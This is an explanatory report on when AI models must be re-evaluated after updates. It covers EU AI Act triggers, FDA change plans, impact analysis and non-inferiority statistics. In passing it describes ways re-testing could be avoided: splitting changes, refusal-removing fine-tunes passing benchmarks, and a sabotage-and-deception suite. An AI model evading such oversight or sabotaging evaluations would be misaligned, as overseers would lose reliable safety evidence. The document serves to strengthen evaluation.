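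The process begins before release, when the company writes a safety framework that describes and justifies the trigger points at which it will run "lighter-touch" evaluations (Measure 1.2). The company can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. It can adapt a framework that METR (2025) released into the public domain, which has sections on timing, similarly safe models and updating reports.

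At each trigger point the company runs its lighter tests, which may be fully automated. These need not meet a full assessment's standards for rigour, elicitation, staffing and external evaluation. The company also monitors the model in use and considers serious incidents. If any of this looks worrying, the company widens or deepens the assessment, or goes through the full process.

In the full process, the company

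1. identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose;
2. analyses each one, including by testing the model;
3. decides whether the risks are acceptable;
4. adds safeguards if they are not, and starts again.

The developer must do this before it first puts the model on the market. It then writes a Model Report for the AI Office, explaining why the risks are acceptable and naming the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). These are in effect validity conditions, and they are probably the most useful part of the Code for anyone drafting a private agreement, because the developer has to commit to them before it knows what the next update will be.

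The company has to repeat the full process and update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its explanation has been "materially undermined" (Measure 7.6). The examples of such grounds cover most of the triggers above:

- one of the conditions named in the report has come true;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further post-training, more tools or more inference compute;
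- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new developments cast doubt on the earlier tests, or much better tests have become available.

If the company makes a change that calls for an update, it must finish both the full process and the new report before it releases the change. If the update has another cause, the company has a reasonable time to finish them. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk.

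"Full" is slightly misleading, because the company can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", and it makes the first judgement about which parts qualify.

The same is true of "materially". A company that decides an update has changed nothing material writes no new report, and the AI Office may not hear about the update until the six-month date. The evaluator and the customers may never hear about it, because the full reports go to the AI Office and the company publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An evaluator who wants a say in whether an update is material needs a contract that provides one.

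The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models for breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office expects to keep relying mainly on technical discussions with companies, and to use its formal powers where those are not enough. Companies may therefore learn what "materially" means in private meetings, which does little to help an evaluator draft a clause.

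### Relief for "similarly safe or safer" models

Re-testing a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed would waste scarce specialists' time, and Samwald and colleagues relax the requirements for such models, one risk at a time. The company must compare the model with a safe reference model, normally one that has been through the full process with an acceptable result and whose report the AI Office has received. Models released before the Code's publication can also serve as the reference. The company must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

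A model then counts as similarly safe or safer for a given risk if it meets three conditions. First, the company foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. Third, the company knows of no difference in the models' abilities, tendencies, safeguards or design that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

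As part of the full process, signatories must normally have qualified independent evaluators test the model, so in principle a material change requires new outside testing before it goes on sale. If the model is similarly safe or safer with respect to a given risk, signatories don't have to arrange this testing for that risk (Appendix 3.5). Nor do they have to give external evaluators free access after release to the most capable version and the one with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5). If these exemptions cover every identified risk, signatories can also skip the six-month update.

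The developer makes this assessment about its own model and sends the justification to the AI Office. It doesn't have to show the justification to the evaluator whose work the assessment made unnecessary, but a one-sentence contract clause could require it to.

A more basic problem is that a fine-tune that removes refusals can easily pass the benchmark condition, because its abilities are unchanged or slightly worse. The condition works well for a smaller or older model that can't do as much. The fine-tune would fail only the last condition, and only if the company knew of the difference, which it would not if it had tested only abilities. The Code requires a wide safety margin where measurements are uncertain, and a regulator would be unlikely to accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse. But parties to a private agreement should not grant similar relief unless the developer has tested the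 safeguards as well as the abilities.

### Splitting a large change

Any trigger that applies to each modification separately gives developers an incentive to make modifications smaller. Suppose a contract makes a full re-evaluation due when a modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the developer plans further training that would use 40%. A single run would trigger the re-evaluation, but two runs of 20% each would not, even though the final model would have had the same amount of training. This can happen without any intent to avoid re-evaluation, because a company that ships every week routinely splits its work.

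A cumulative count removes the advantage. The parties add up the compute of every modification since the last full re-evaluation and divide by the compute of the version that the evaluator tested:

*S* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / *C*₀

A re-evaluation is due when *S* exceeds one third. After the second 20% run *S* is 0.4, and the trigger fires.

The contract has to fix *C*₀ at the tested version. If it instead measures each modification against the total so far, the allowance grows with every run. A run of just under a third of the original brings the total to about 1.33 times the original, and the next run can add just under a third of that. After three such runs, the total is nearly 2.4 times the original without any re-evaluation.

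In its section on downstream modifiers, the European Commission compares "the modification" with the original model and gives no rule for adding several modifications together. It does expect original providers to keep a running total if their models start below 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. They must monitor compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that they will. Compute used to generate private training data counts, even for samples the company later discards, but compute used for evaluations doesn't. So developers can evidently keep a running total, but this one serves to classify the model, and there is no second threshold above 10²⁵ FLOP.

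Counting compute would still not catch Change C. Even if each of the twelve refreshes were as large as Change B, together they would use only twelve millionths of the original compute. Frequent small updates need either a different count, such as releases since the last test, or a comparison with the baseline instead of the previous week's version. If the refusal rate fell by one percentage point a week, no weekly comparison would look alarming, but by the end of the quarter the rate would be twelve points below the baseline.

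The Code is better than the compute guideline in this respect. A signatory has to ask whether the explanation in its last Model Report still holds, so small changes add up against a fixed document. The relief for similarly safe models is less clear. A version that relied on the relief arguably can't serve as the reference for the next version, because it skipped part of the full process, but Samwald and colleagues do not expressly rule it out. If a company could move the reference forward each time, a series of negligible changes might produce a last version very different from the first. A contract that names the baseline snapshot as the only reference avoids the question.

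### The triggers applied to the invented example

The most obvious version of each trigger would miss all three changes during the quarter, or would require a re-evaluation only after something had gone wrong.

| Trigger | Change A: new prompt, looser filter | Change B: fine-tune on 5,000 dialogues | Change C: twelve weekly refreshes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due |
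| One third of original compute | No training at all | One millionth | Negligible, even added together |
| Rise in a capability score | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible, if compared with the baseline |
| Serious incident | Only after harm | Only after harm | Only after harm |
| New tools or users | None | None | None |

Change A is the easiest case to fix. Because the developer is loosening the filter on purpose, the contract can list the safeguards that the baseline relied on, make any weakening of them a trigger, and require the developer to tell the evaluator. The Code has much the same effect, but less directly. If a signatory judged a risk acceptable because of the filter, loosening it undermines that judgement, and the signatory must go through the full process before the new prompt goes live. If the judgement never depended on the filter, the signatory may need to do nothing.

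The one-third guideline does not apply to Change B, because the developer is modifying its own model. The European Commission treats anything a provider does to its model after the main training run as a change to the same model. Under the Code, further post-training matters if it changes the model materially, which nobody can tell from the training log. It is therefore sensible to run a lighter evaluation after every fine-tune, and the contract can state that training of any size on data that the baseline did not cover makes a $30,000 screening re-evaluation due.

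The refreshes in Change C come too quickly for each to go through the full process. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations in that process, and the developer would finish four more refreshes before the evaluator had reported on the first. Screening each refresh is feasible but would cost $360,000 over the quarter, more than the baseline. Screening every fourth refresh against the baseline would cost $90,000, but a fault that appeared just after one test could stay in the product for about three weeks before the next, unless the developer runs automated checks in between.

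## Agreeing in advance which changes need which tests

A trigger establishes that a re-evaluation is due, but not which tests to run. The parties can agree on the tests in advance through a change plan, which lists the modifications a developer expects to make and the tests each must pass. The most developed version comes from medicine, where manufacturers want to retrain AI devices on new patient data without asking the regulator for permission each time.

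### How the FDA's change plans work

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medical devices can go on sale. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022. A manufacturer can now submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again.

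The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025 with the same three components. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the new version also explains when a modification still needs a new submission. The recommendations are not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that meets the legal requirements. In a separate draft, the FDA proposes similar plans for medical devices in general.

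The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. It states how often updates will happen, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every device will get the same ones. The FDA recommends listing only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The manufacturer fixes the measurements, statistical tests and pass marks in advance, and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares the modified device with both the original and the latest version, which makes a slow decline over many updates easier to spot. If the device fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause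 unrelated to the plan. An AI contract should include the same rule, because a developer that can rerun a noisy test without limit will eventually pass it.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains why the planned tests are sufficient. The assessment also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. A traceability table shows which methods in the protocol apply to each change.

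The FDA illustrates this with invented devices, including software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software to reduce false alarms. The retrained version's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) may fall below the original's by no more than a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening on a test that the parties agree to tolerate. If the retrained version meets both conditions, the manufacturer can release it, tell users, update the labelling and file a record.

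If the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan has no method for testing predictions. In another of the FDA's examples, the plan covers retraining a program that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. That also requires a new submission, even though the plan listed the change itself.

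Change A in the invented AI example resembles the alarm software, because the developer is loosening a refusal filter to reduce its false alarms, which are refusals of harmless requests. A change plan could therefore require that the model refuse fewer harmless requests and that its refusal rate for harmful requests stay within an agreed margin of the baseline.

A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device. An evaluator has no such power, so the contract needs its own penalty. The simplest would bar the developer from citing the baseline evaluation for any version it modified outside the plan.

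The manufacturer can't simply rewrite the plan after a bad result, because changes to the plan generally need a new review, though the FDA concentrates on what is different. When the FDA and a manufacturer can't agree on a plan, the FDA may authorise the device without one. Similarly, if a developer and an evaluator disagree about a class of changes, they could leave it out of the plan and go ahead with the baseline evaluation.

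The EU's AI Act contains a rule similar to the FDA scheme for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. If the provider determined a change at the time of the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation, the change does not count as a "substantial modification" and needs no new assessment.

### Who classifies a change

Under the FDA scheme, the manufacturer decides whether a change falls within the plan. It checks whether the plan lists the change and whether it followed the protocol, then records its conclusions. It can consult the FDA in doubtful cases but doesn't have to wait for approval of each update, so the process is quick. The process works because the FDA has already approved the criteria and can act against a manufacturer that misapplies them.

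AI developers usually have more freedom than that. Auditors who follow the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) check that a company's policies list the significant changes that lead to an audit, such as updates, retraining or shifts in use. They also look for a record of changes since the previous version and evidence that the company re-tested models after repairing them. But the guidelines largely leave the company and the auditor to decide which changes are "significant". If the company's definition is too narrow, an auditor may not object until the next annual assessment, long after customers have started using the new version.

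The evaluator can make the decision instead. UMass Chan Medical School's *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment* sets out the terms of its AI Assurance Lab, which assesses AI systems for medical learners. The changes that may lead to reassessment are

- a new model or system version;
- material changes to instructions, prompts or the logic that generates responses;
- changes to the sources the system retrieves, its citations or the way it updates evidence;
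- changes to guardrails, escalation rules or safety controls;
- a different intended use, group of learners, clinical subject or workflow;
- changes that may affect commercial influence, privacy, logging or oversight.

This list would cover all three changes in the invented example. When an applicant fixes a problem and asks for more testing, the lab decides whether the system needs a full reassessment or only a limited one. It confirms the scope, materials, schedule and fee in writing before starting. The applicant can check a draft report for factual errors but has no control over the ratings.

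UMass Chan Medical School's terms specify who decides, but not which changes qualify for a limited reassessment. The applicant learns the scope and fee only when it asks for one. That may be acceptable for a product that changes twice a year, but a developer making fourteen changes a quarter would have to negotiate more than once a week.

Both arrangements have an obvious bias. A developer gains by calling a change minor, while an evaluator who charges for each test earns more by calling it major. For frequent updates, the most workable compromise is probably for the developer to classify each change immediately by answering fixed questions, and for the evaluator to have a few days to move it into a stricter class. The questions could be:

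1. Does the plan list this change, and did the developer follow the protocol?
2. Did any weights change, and on what data?
3. Did any safeguard that the baseline relied on become weaker?
4. Did the model gain tools, users or computing power?
5. Which claims in the baseline report depend on something that has changed?

The evaluator should see the answers even when the developer concludes that no test is needed, because mistakes in these cases are the least likely to be noticed. It could also examine a random sample of these cases in detail.

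### Linking safety claims to their evidence

Answering the last question requires an impact analysis, a written account of which earlier findings a modification could invalidate. The analysis has to start from the claims in the evaluation report, because people rely on those claims and several suites may support one of them. The parties can do most of the work at the baseline by recording the evidence for each claim and the parts of the system it depends on. Part of that record for the invented model might look like this:

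| Claim | Evidence | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The public cannot get usable instructions for a weapon | Harmful-request suite; expert red-teaming | Weights, system prompt, refusal filter |
| The model cannot carry out a complex computer intrusion alone | Agentic hacking suite | Weights, tools, harness, token limit |
| The model does not sabotage work in the evaluator's test environment | Agentic sabotage suite | Weights, the evaluator's prompt and tools |
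| The model does not flatter users into bad decisions | Sycophancy suite | Weights, system prompt |

When the developer modifies the system, it marks the changed parts and looks for the claims that depend on them. Loosening the filter affects only the claim about weapons. The new system prompt affects that claim and the one about flattery. The claims about intrusion and sabotage can stand, assuming the evaluator ran all three agentic suites with its own prompts and with the filter switched off. If it used the developer's prompt, the new prompt would affect those claims too, so the record has to include such details.

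Public reports often leave out test settings. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the report lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. Reporting was least complete when developers reported on their own models. Reuel and colleagues propose tracing every score through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the particular subset and scoring rule. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" is for the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500. A confidential evaluation report may well contain more than a public one, but the contract should still list the settings that the evaluator has to record, because nobody can judge whether a new prompt invalidates a score without knowing the old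 prompt.

Impact analysis is much less useful when the weights change, because every claim in the table depends on them. The experiment with bad car-maintenance advice showed that the subject of the training data doesn't narrow down which claims need retesting. For a change like B, the analysis can help the evaluator decide which suites to run first and which expensive ones might wait for the results, but it can rarely show that a claim still holds without a new test.

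### What can carry over

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, offers a way to decide when it is reasonable to rely on carried-over evidence. Each result belongs to a particular object, population of cases, set of conditions, outcome and period. The evaluator compares these five fields with those of the new claim. Wherever they differ, the evaluator needs separate evidence that the difference doesn't matter.

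Change B gives the model new weights, so the object being tested is different even if the test questions, conditions and scoring stay the same. The old model's refusal score is therefore not evidence about the new model's score, even though the new model was made from the old one and may keep its product name.

According to Reynolds, an evaluator can often reuse its task definitions, case selection rules, reference answers, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the system after an update. When the tested version changes materially, the evaluator needs new evidence for claims about what the model produces. The amount should depend on the stakes, how broad the claim is and how much the developer discloses. More re-testing should be expected if the developer won't explain the update than if it hands over the training data.

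Evidence about an unchanged part can still go out of date. In one of Reynolds's hypothetical examples, lawyers catch 90% of the defects in drafts written by several AI systems. The weaker systems tend to invent citations, which are easy to spot, while the stronger ones tend to omit an important case, which is harder to notice. The 90% average therefore overstates how well review works for the best systems, even though the reviewers and their instructions are the same.

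A refusal filter can have the same problem. The share of harmful answers that reach a user is

P(harm reaches user) = P(model produces harm) × P(filter misses it, given that it is harmful)

Suppose that at baseline the model produces harmful answers to 2% of test requests and the filter misses 5% of those answers, so 0.1% of requests result in a harmful answer getting through. After Change B, the evaluator re-tests the model without the filter and finds harmful answers to 6% of requests. If the filter still misses 5% of them, 0.3% will get through. But the fine-tuned model may phrase its harmful answers in a polite customer-service style that was rare in the filter's earlier inputs. If the filter misses 20% of those answers, 1.2% will get through, four times the estimate. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by testing the model and filter together.

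Keeping the result for each question as well as the average also helps. Reynolds cites an experiment in which adding irrelevant text to benchmark questions typically moved the average score by less than one percentage point but moved scores on individual questions by nearly seven. The average may therefore barely change even when the model has become worse on some questions, and a particular claim could depend on those questions.

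Frequent retraining also raises the question of whether a successful test of one refresh is evidence about the next. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained models to detect false answers, using nine base models and four amounts of training data. They ran each of the 36 resulting "recipes" 59 times with different random seeds. In one recipe, most runs were about 97% accurate, but roughly one in five fell below the required level, and several did little better than guessing. Another recipe never failed on one task, but failed in most runs after Choi and colleagues adapted it to a related task.

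These were classifiers trained on a narrow task, and a large developer would probably notice if a chat model collapsed completely. The weekly refreshes in Change C may also be much more stable, but the developer still can't treat them as copies of the version the evaluator tested. If a refresh procedure went wrong in one run out of a hundred, independently each time, the chance of at least one bad refresh in twelve would be 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. A change plan can approve the procedure once, but it still needs to include a test of the resulting models.

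### Reviewing the developer's method

An evaluator can sometimes review the developer's method and results instead of running the test itself. This may be the only practical choice when the test needs equipment the evaluator doesn't have.

OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. OpenAI fine-tuned the model as a malicious person might, to find out whether it could reach "High" capability, a danger level in OpenAI's own safety framework, in areas such as biology or hacking. Outside assessors then spent several weeks reviewing the method, including records of the test runs, and recommended improvements. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response and published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, with its reasons for rejecting the others.

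According to OpenAI, few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such large experiments, so independent tests would probably have revealed less about the worst case. That is plausible, but it is the company's own explanation for why outsiders did not run the test. A review of this kind can find a weak method or a conclusion that the results don't support, but it is less likely to find a mistake in runs that the reviewers never saw.

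The main advantage for re-evaluation is that one review can cover several updates. The evaluator approves the developer's test procedure at the baseline, and the developer repeats it after each change and hands over the results. The FDA scheme divides the work similarly, with the manufacturer running the tests under a protocol that the regulator has already reviewed. An AI contract would need some protection against selective reporting. It could require the developer to supply the logs of every run, including failed and abandoned ones, and allow the evaluator to repeat a few tests of its choice.

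This suits an expensive test with a stable procedure and clear scoring. It is a poor substitute for expert red-teaming, where much of the value comes from people with no stake in the product trying things the developer hadn't thought of.

### A plan for the three changes

The table below applies these ideas to the invented example and gives each of the ten suites a subject. Suites 1 to 6 are automated, 7 to 9 are agentic, and 10 is the expert red-teaming. The last column lists the refreshes at which the evaluator runs each suite.

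| Suite | Change A: new prompt, looser filter | Change B: fine-tune on 5,000 dialogues | Change C: refreshes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmful requests | Repeat: the filter blocks less | Repeat: ordinary data can weaken refusals | 4, 8, 12 |
| 2. Harmless requests | Repeat: needless refusals should fall | Repeat: refusals may also increase | 4, 8, 12 |
| 3. Sycophancy | Repeat: the prompt can alter tone | Repeat: service dialogues may teach the model to please | 4, 8, 12 |
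| 4. Misbehaviour on unrelated questions | Repeat: the prompt precedes every answer | Repeat: narrow training can have broad effects | 4, 8, 12 |
| 5. Biology and chemistry questions | Repeat as a check: no change expected | Repeat as a check: no rise expected | 4, 8, 12 |
| 6. Coding and hacking questions | Repeat as a check: no change expected | Repeat: the result decides whether to run 7 and 8 | 4, 8, 12 |
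| 7. Hacking exercises | Carry over: same weights, filter was off | Carry over if 6 shows no rise | 4 |
| 8. Long autonomous tasks | Carry over: same weights, filter was off | Carry over if 6 shows no rise | 8 |
| 9. Sabotage and deception | Carry over: same weights, evaluator's own prompt | Repeat: tendencies can change outside the training subject | 12 |
| 10. Expert red-teaming | Repeat: the experts attacked the old filter | Carry over if 1 stays within the agreed margin | Carry over on the same condition |

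The evaluator repeats all six automated suites even where the impact analysis predicts no effect. The suites are cheap to run, and an unexpected result would show that the analysis is wrong somewhere. The analysis might then also be wrong about the more expensive suites that the parties chose not to repeat.

At the baseline prices, Change A is the most expensive single change. Screening and red-teaming bring its total cost to $180,000, even though it doesn't alter the model's weights. The evaluator could reduce this cost by saving the attacks from the baseline and replaying them automatically against the new filter. That would show whether old attacks now succeed, but it wouldn't produce new ones. It is a reasonable first step if the developer has loosened the filter for one narrow subject, such as medical questions.

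Change B costs $70,000 if the automated suites flag no problems. If the original model refused some of the hacking exercises, its carried-over score understates its ability, and a fine-tune that weakens refusals could raise the score without teaching the model anything. The evaluator should therefore check the baseline logs for refusals before relying on that score.

For Change C, the evaluator can't exclude any suite by subject because the developer doesn't yet know what the refreshes will contain. It therefore runs one agentic suite with each of the three screenings, which brings the total for the quarter to $210,000. The evaluator compares all the results with the baseline snapshot. Running only one suite each time leaves gaps. If a refresh harms hacking safeguards in week 5, the evaluator might not run another hacking exercise until the next quarter.

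Testing each change separately would also miss the combined effect of A and B. The filter catches some of the harmful answers that the model fails to refuse. If the evaluator tests the looser filter with the old weights and the new weights with the old filter, both may pass, but customers will get the looser filter and weaker refusals together. The FDA expects manufacturers to consider such interactions in the impact assessment. If the developer releases A and B together, the evaluator can test the combination for $220,000, compared with $250,000 for two separate re-evaluations. The whole quarter would then cost $430,000, which is more than the baseline but about a tenth of the cost of a full re-evaluation after every change.

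### Where the medical comparison fails

Every change under an FDA plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA applies this limit strictly. In one of its examples, a manufacturer retrains software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays so that it also finds collapsed lungs. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but it needs a new submission. In another example, doctors use software to analyse skin lesions. The manufacturer can extend the software to more smartphones under its plan, but cannot release a version for patients under it.

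The manufacturer also needs the intended use to design the tests, because it determines which patients the test data should represent and what counts as an error. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same version may answer questions about refunds, write software and discuss a user's medical symptoms, and no set of test questions represents all the people who use it. A customer can also put the model to a new use without the developer changing anything.

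A plan for such a model has to be organised around the specific claims in the baseline report, because the parties can define the users, conditions and errors for a single claim, such as one about weapons instructions, but not for the model as a whole. The plan therefore offers no protection against harms that the baseline didn't cover. OpenAI's testing had a similar gap before the GPT-4o update, when the company didn't test for sycophancy.

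The other difficulty is that the FDA wants specific changes, and "twelve refreshes" is not specific. The FDA's advice on devices that update themselves is more helpful, because it suggests limiting the range of automatic updates. An AI plan could similarly cover only refreshes that use a particular training method, named sources of data and no more than a set amount of training. The developer would give up some freedom in return for lighter tests, and might reasonably decide the exchange isn't worth it.

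The medical scheme fits better when a company turns a general model into a product with one purpose. A downstream modifier that sells a customer-service assistant can say who will use it, what a wrong answer looks like and which changes it expects to make. But the company still depends on the developer of the underlying model. As Reynolds points out, such a company needs notice when the model, its safety layer or its programming interface changes, and enough information to keep the tested version fixed. If the developer won't provide these, the company may have to make a narrower claim about its product or abandon the use.

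## Telling a real change from random variation

Several decisions in the change plan for the invented example depend on small differences in scores. After Change B, the evaluator can skip two agentic suites if the automated hacking suite shows no rise, and can skip expert red-teaming if the harmful-request suite stays within an agreed margin. But scores vary between runs even when the model hasn't changed. Parties who ignore this will sometimes pay for re-tests because of one unlucky run, or approve a version that has become worse.

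### Why identical tests give different results

A suite is a sample of the requests people might make, so a different set of questions would give a somewhat different score. Even with the same questions, the score can vary for several reasons.

A model normally picks each token partly at random. Evaluators can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to 0, so that the model picks the most likely token every time, but its answers can still vary between runs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the operations, which can change with the hardware, the serving software and the other requests the computer is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one the model picks.

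In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured random variation at Amazon by giving the open model Llama-3.1 8B the same 25,282 questions several times. When they repeated the same command, 1.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong. When they changed the hardware or serving software, which in theory should make no difference, up to 2.8% switched. Most of the switches cancelled out, so the overall score moved by no more than 0.14 percentage points, but scores on some individual benchmarks moved by more than half a point. They also cite earlier research in which the accuracy of reasoning models varied by up to 9% under such conditions.

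Agentic tests vary more. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had three models attempt the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably reduce the variation. In two attempts at the same task, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first attempt, the model searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while in the second it searched more widely and solved the task. Tools can also add variation, for instance through timing.

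Many suites also use an AI model to grade the answers, and its grading can vary too. The largest figure comes from Scale, which sells agent evaluation and reports that results from the same test changed by up to 10–15% from day to day. In these internal tests, AI judges scored a student-assistant chatbot on qualities such as staying on topic and resisting attempts to get round its rules. Scale hasn't published the full data, and it presents the figure while promoting its own remedy, a panel of three judges that it says cut the variation by at least half. It also suspects that providers were altering the models from day to day, in which case some of the variation was not random. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much graders usually vary, though it is still a reason to check them.

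Grading contributed less to the variation in scores in *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents. Scores from five identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, and about 60% of the variance came from whether the agent completed its tasks. The agent passed 15 of the 32 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

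Evaluators usually allow for random variation with a significance test. They assume that the two versions are equally safe and calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, they report a real decline in safety.

This limits false alarms but not missed problems, because a small test will rarely find a significant difference even when one exists. As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains, a non-significant result can mean either that the two systems are equivalent or that there was too little data. If a contract keeps old evidence valid whenever a re-test finds "no significant difference", the developer benefits from keeping the re-test small.

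A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator assumes that the new version is unacceptably worse and approves it only if the data make that assumption hard to maintain. Let *p*₀ be the baseline's failure rate, *p*₁ the new version's, and *m* the non-inferiority margin. The evaluator starts from

*p*₁ − *p*₀ ≥ *m*

and rejects it, when each version answers *n* independent items, only if

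(*p*₁ − *p*₀) + 1.645 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*] < *m*

with the measured rates in place of the true ones. The left-hand side is an upper limit on how much worse the new version could plausibly be. The number 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly approving a version at the margin to about 5%.

Suppose the harmful-request suite has 500 items and the parties agree on a margin of two percentage points. The baseline gives harmful answers to 10 items (2%) and the new version to 15 (3%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 16% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the upper confidence limit on the increase is 2.6 points, which exceeds the margin, so the new version fails the non-inferiority test. If it had also given 10 harmful answers, the upper limit would have been 1.5 points and it would have passed.

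The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. When Kübler and colleagues stored part of Llama-3.3 70B's working memory in a more compressed format, its accuracy fell by 0.29 points across about 20,000 questions. The drop was statistically significant, but their standard error of 0.14 points puts the upper limit of the loss at about 0.5 points, so the compressed version would pass under a one-point margin.

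The parties have to choose the margin before they see the results, and this choice matters more than the arithmetic. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares its own margin with that of CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The trial's doctors would accept a result up to 8 points worse, and they measured a difference of 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +3.9. Medical researchers use such tests for harm as well as benefit, and a draft guideline from EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, covers non-inferiority of risk profiles.

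AI researchers sometimes choose a margin to suit the data they have. *CoVeR* (2026), which aims to reduce the number of checks an AI search system makes, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) both used a margin of two points, close to the smallest difference their tests could detect. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* advises a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a review. For a safety claim, the parties should first decide how much worsening they can accept, then pay for enough test items to detect it. They should also compare the margin with the baseline failure rate. A two-point margin is minor if the baseline fails 30% of the time, but it allows failures almost to double if the baseline fails 2% of the time.

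### How many items a test needs

Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 2% to 4%, using an ordinary one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. With separate, independent items for each version, the number needed per version is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

= 6.18 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 900

The 0.842 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. A 500-item suite is too small because it would detect the doubling only about 58% of the time.

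The evaluator can often manage with fewer items by giving both versions the same ones and looking only at those where the results differ. Some items are difficult for any version, and pairing stops them from adding noise to the comparison. Let *f* be the share of items on which one version fails and the other doesn't. The formula that Kübler and colleagues give for the test's power then leads to

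*n* ≈ 6.18 × *f* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

If every disagreement between the two versions is a new failure, *f*, the share of items on which they disagree, is 2%, and about 310 items are enough. If the new version fails on 3% of items that the baseline handled safely but fixes another 1%, *f* is 4% and the evaluator needs about 620 items. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, *f* is 5.8%, and pairing doesn't reduce the number of items needed.

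These numbers are valid only if the items are independent. Ten rewordings of one harmful request are not independent, so a suite of 900 items built from 90 requests may provide little more information than 90 independent items. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for data grouped this way.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times with some added randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and the results for 5,604 of them never changed. Removing those questions cut the benchmark by almost half, and it still caught most of the changes caused by compression. This is riskier after fine-tuning, which may alter the answers that used to be stable.

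The evaluator may have to run an entire agentic suite several times to detect a small change. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation, detecting a two-point improvement on their 500 tasks takes about nine runs per version, and a one-point improvement takes 36. At $40,000 a run, nine runs of one agentic suite would cost $360,000, more than the entire baseline evaluation in the invented example. A single run can be enough to detect a ten-point change, so the agreement should either give agentic suites a wide margin or acknowledge that single runs will detect only large changes.

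### Mistakes across many suites

Each additional test is another opportunity for a false alarm. If ten independent suites each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The plan in the invented example calls for five screenings in the quarter: two in total for Changes A and B, and three for Change C. Each screening runs six automated suites, so there are 30 tests and a 79% chance of at least one false alarm.

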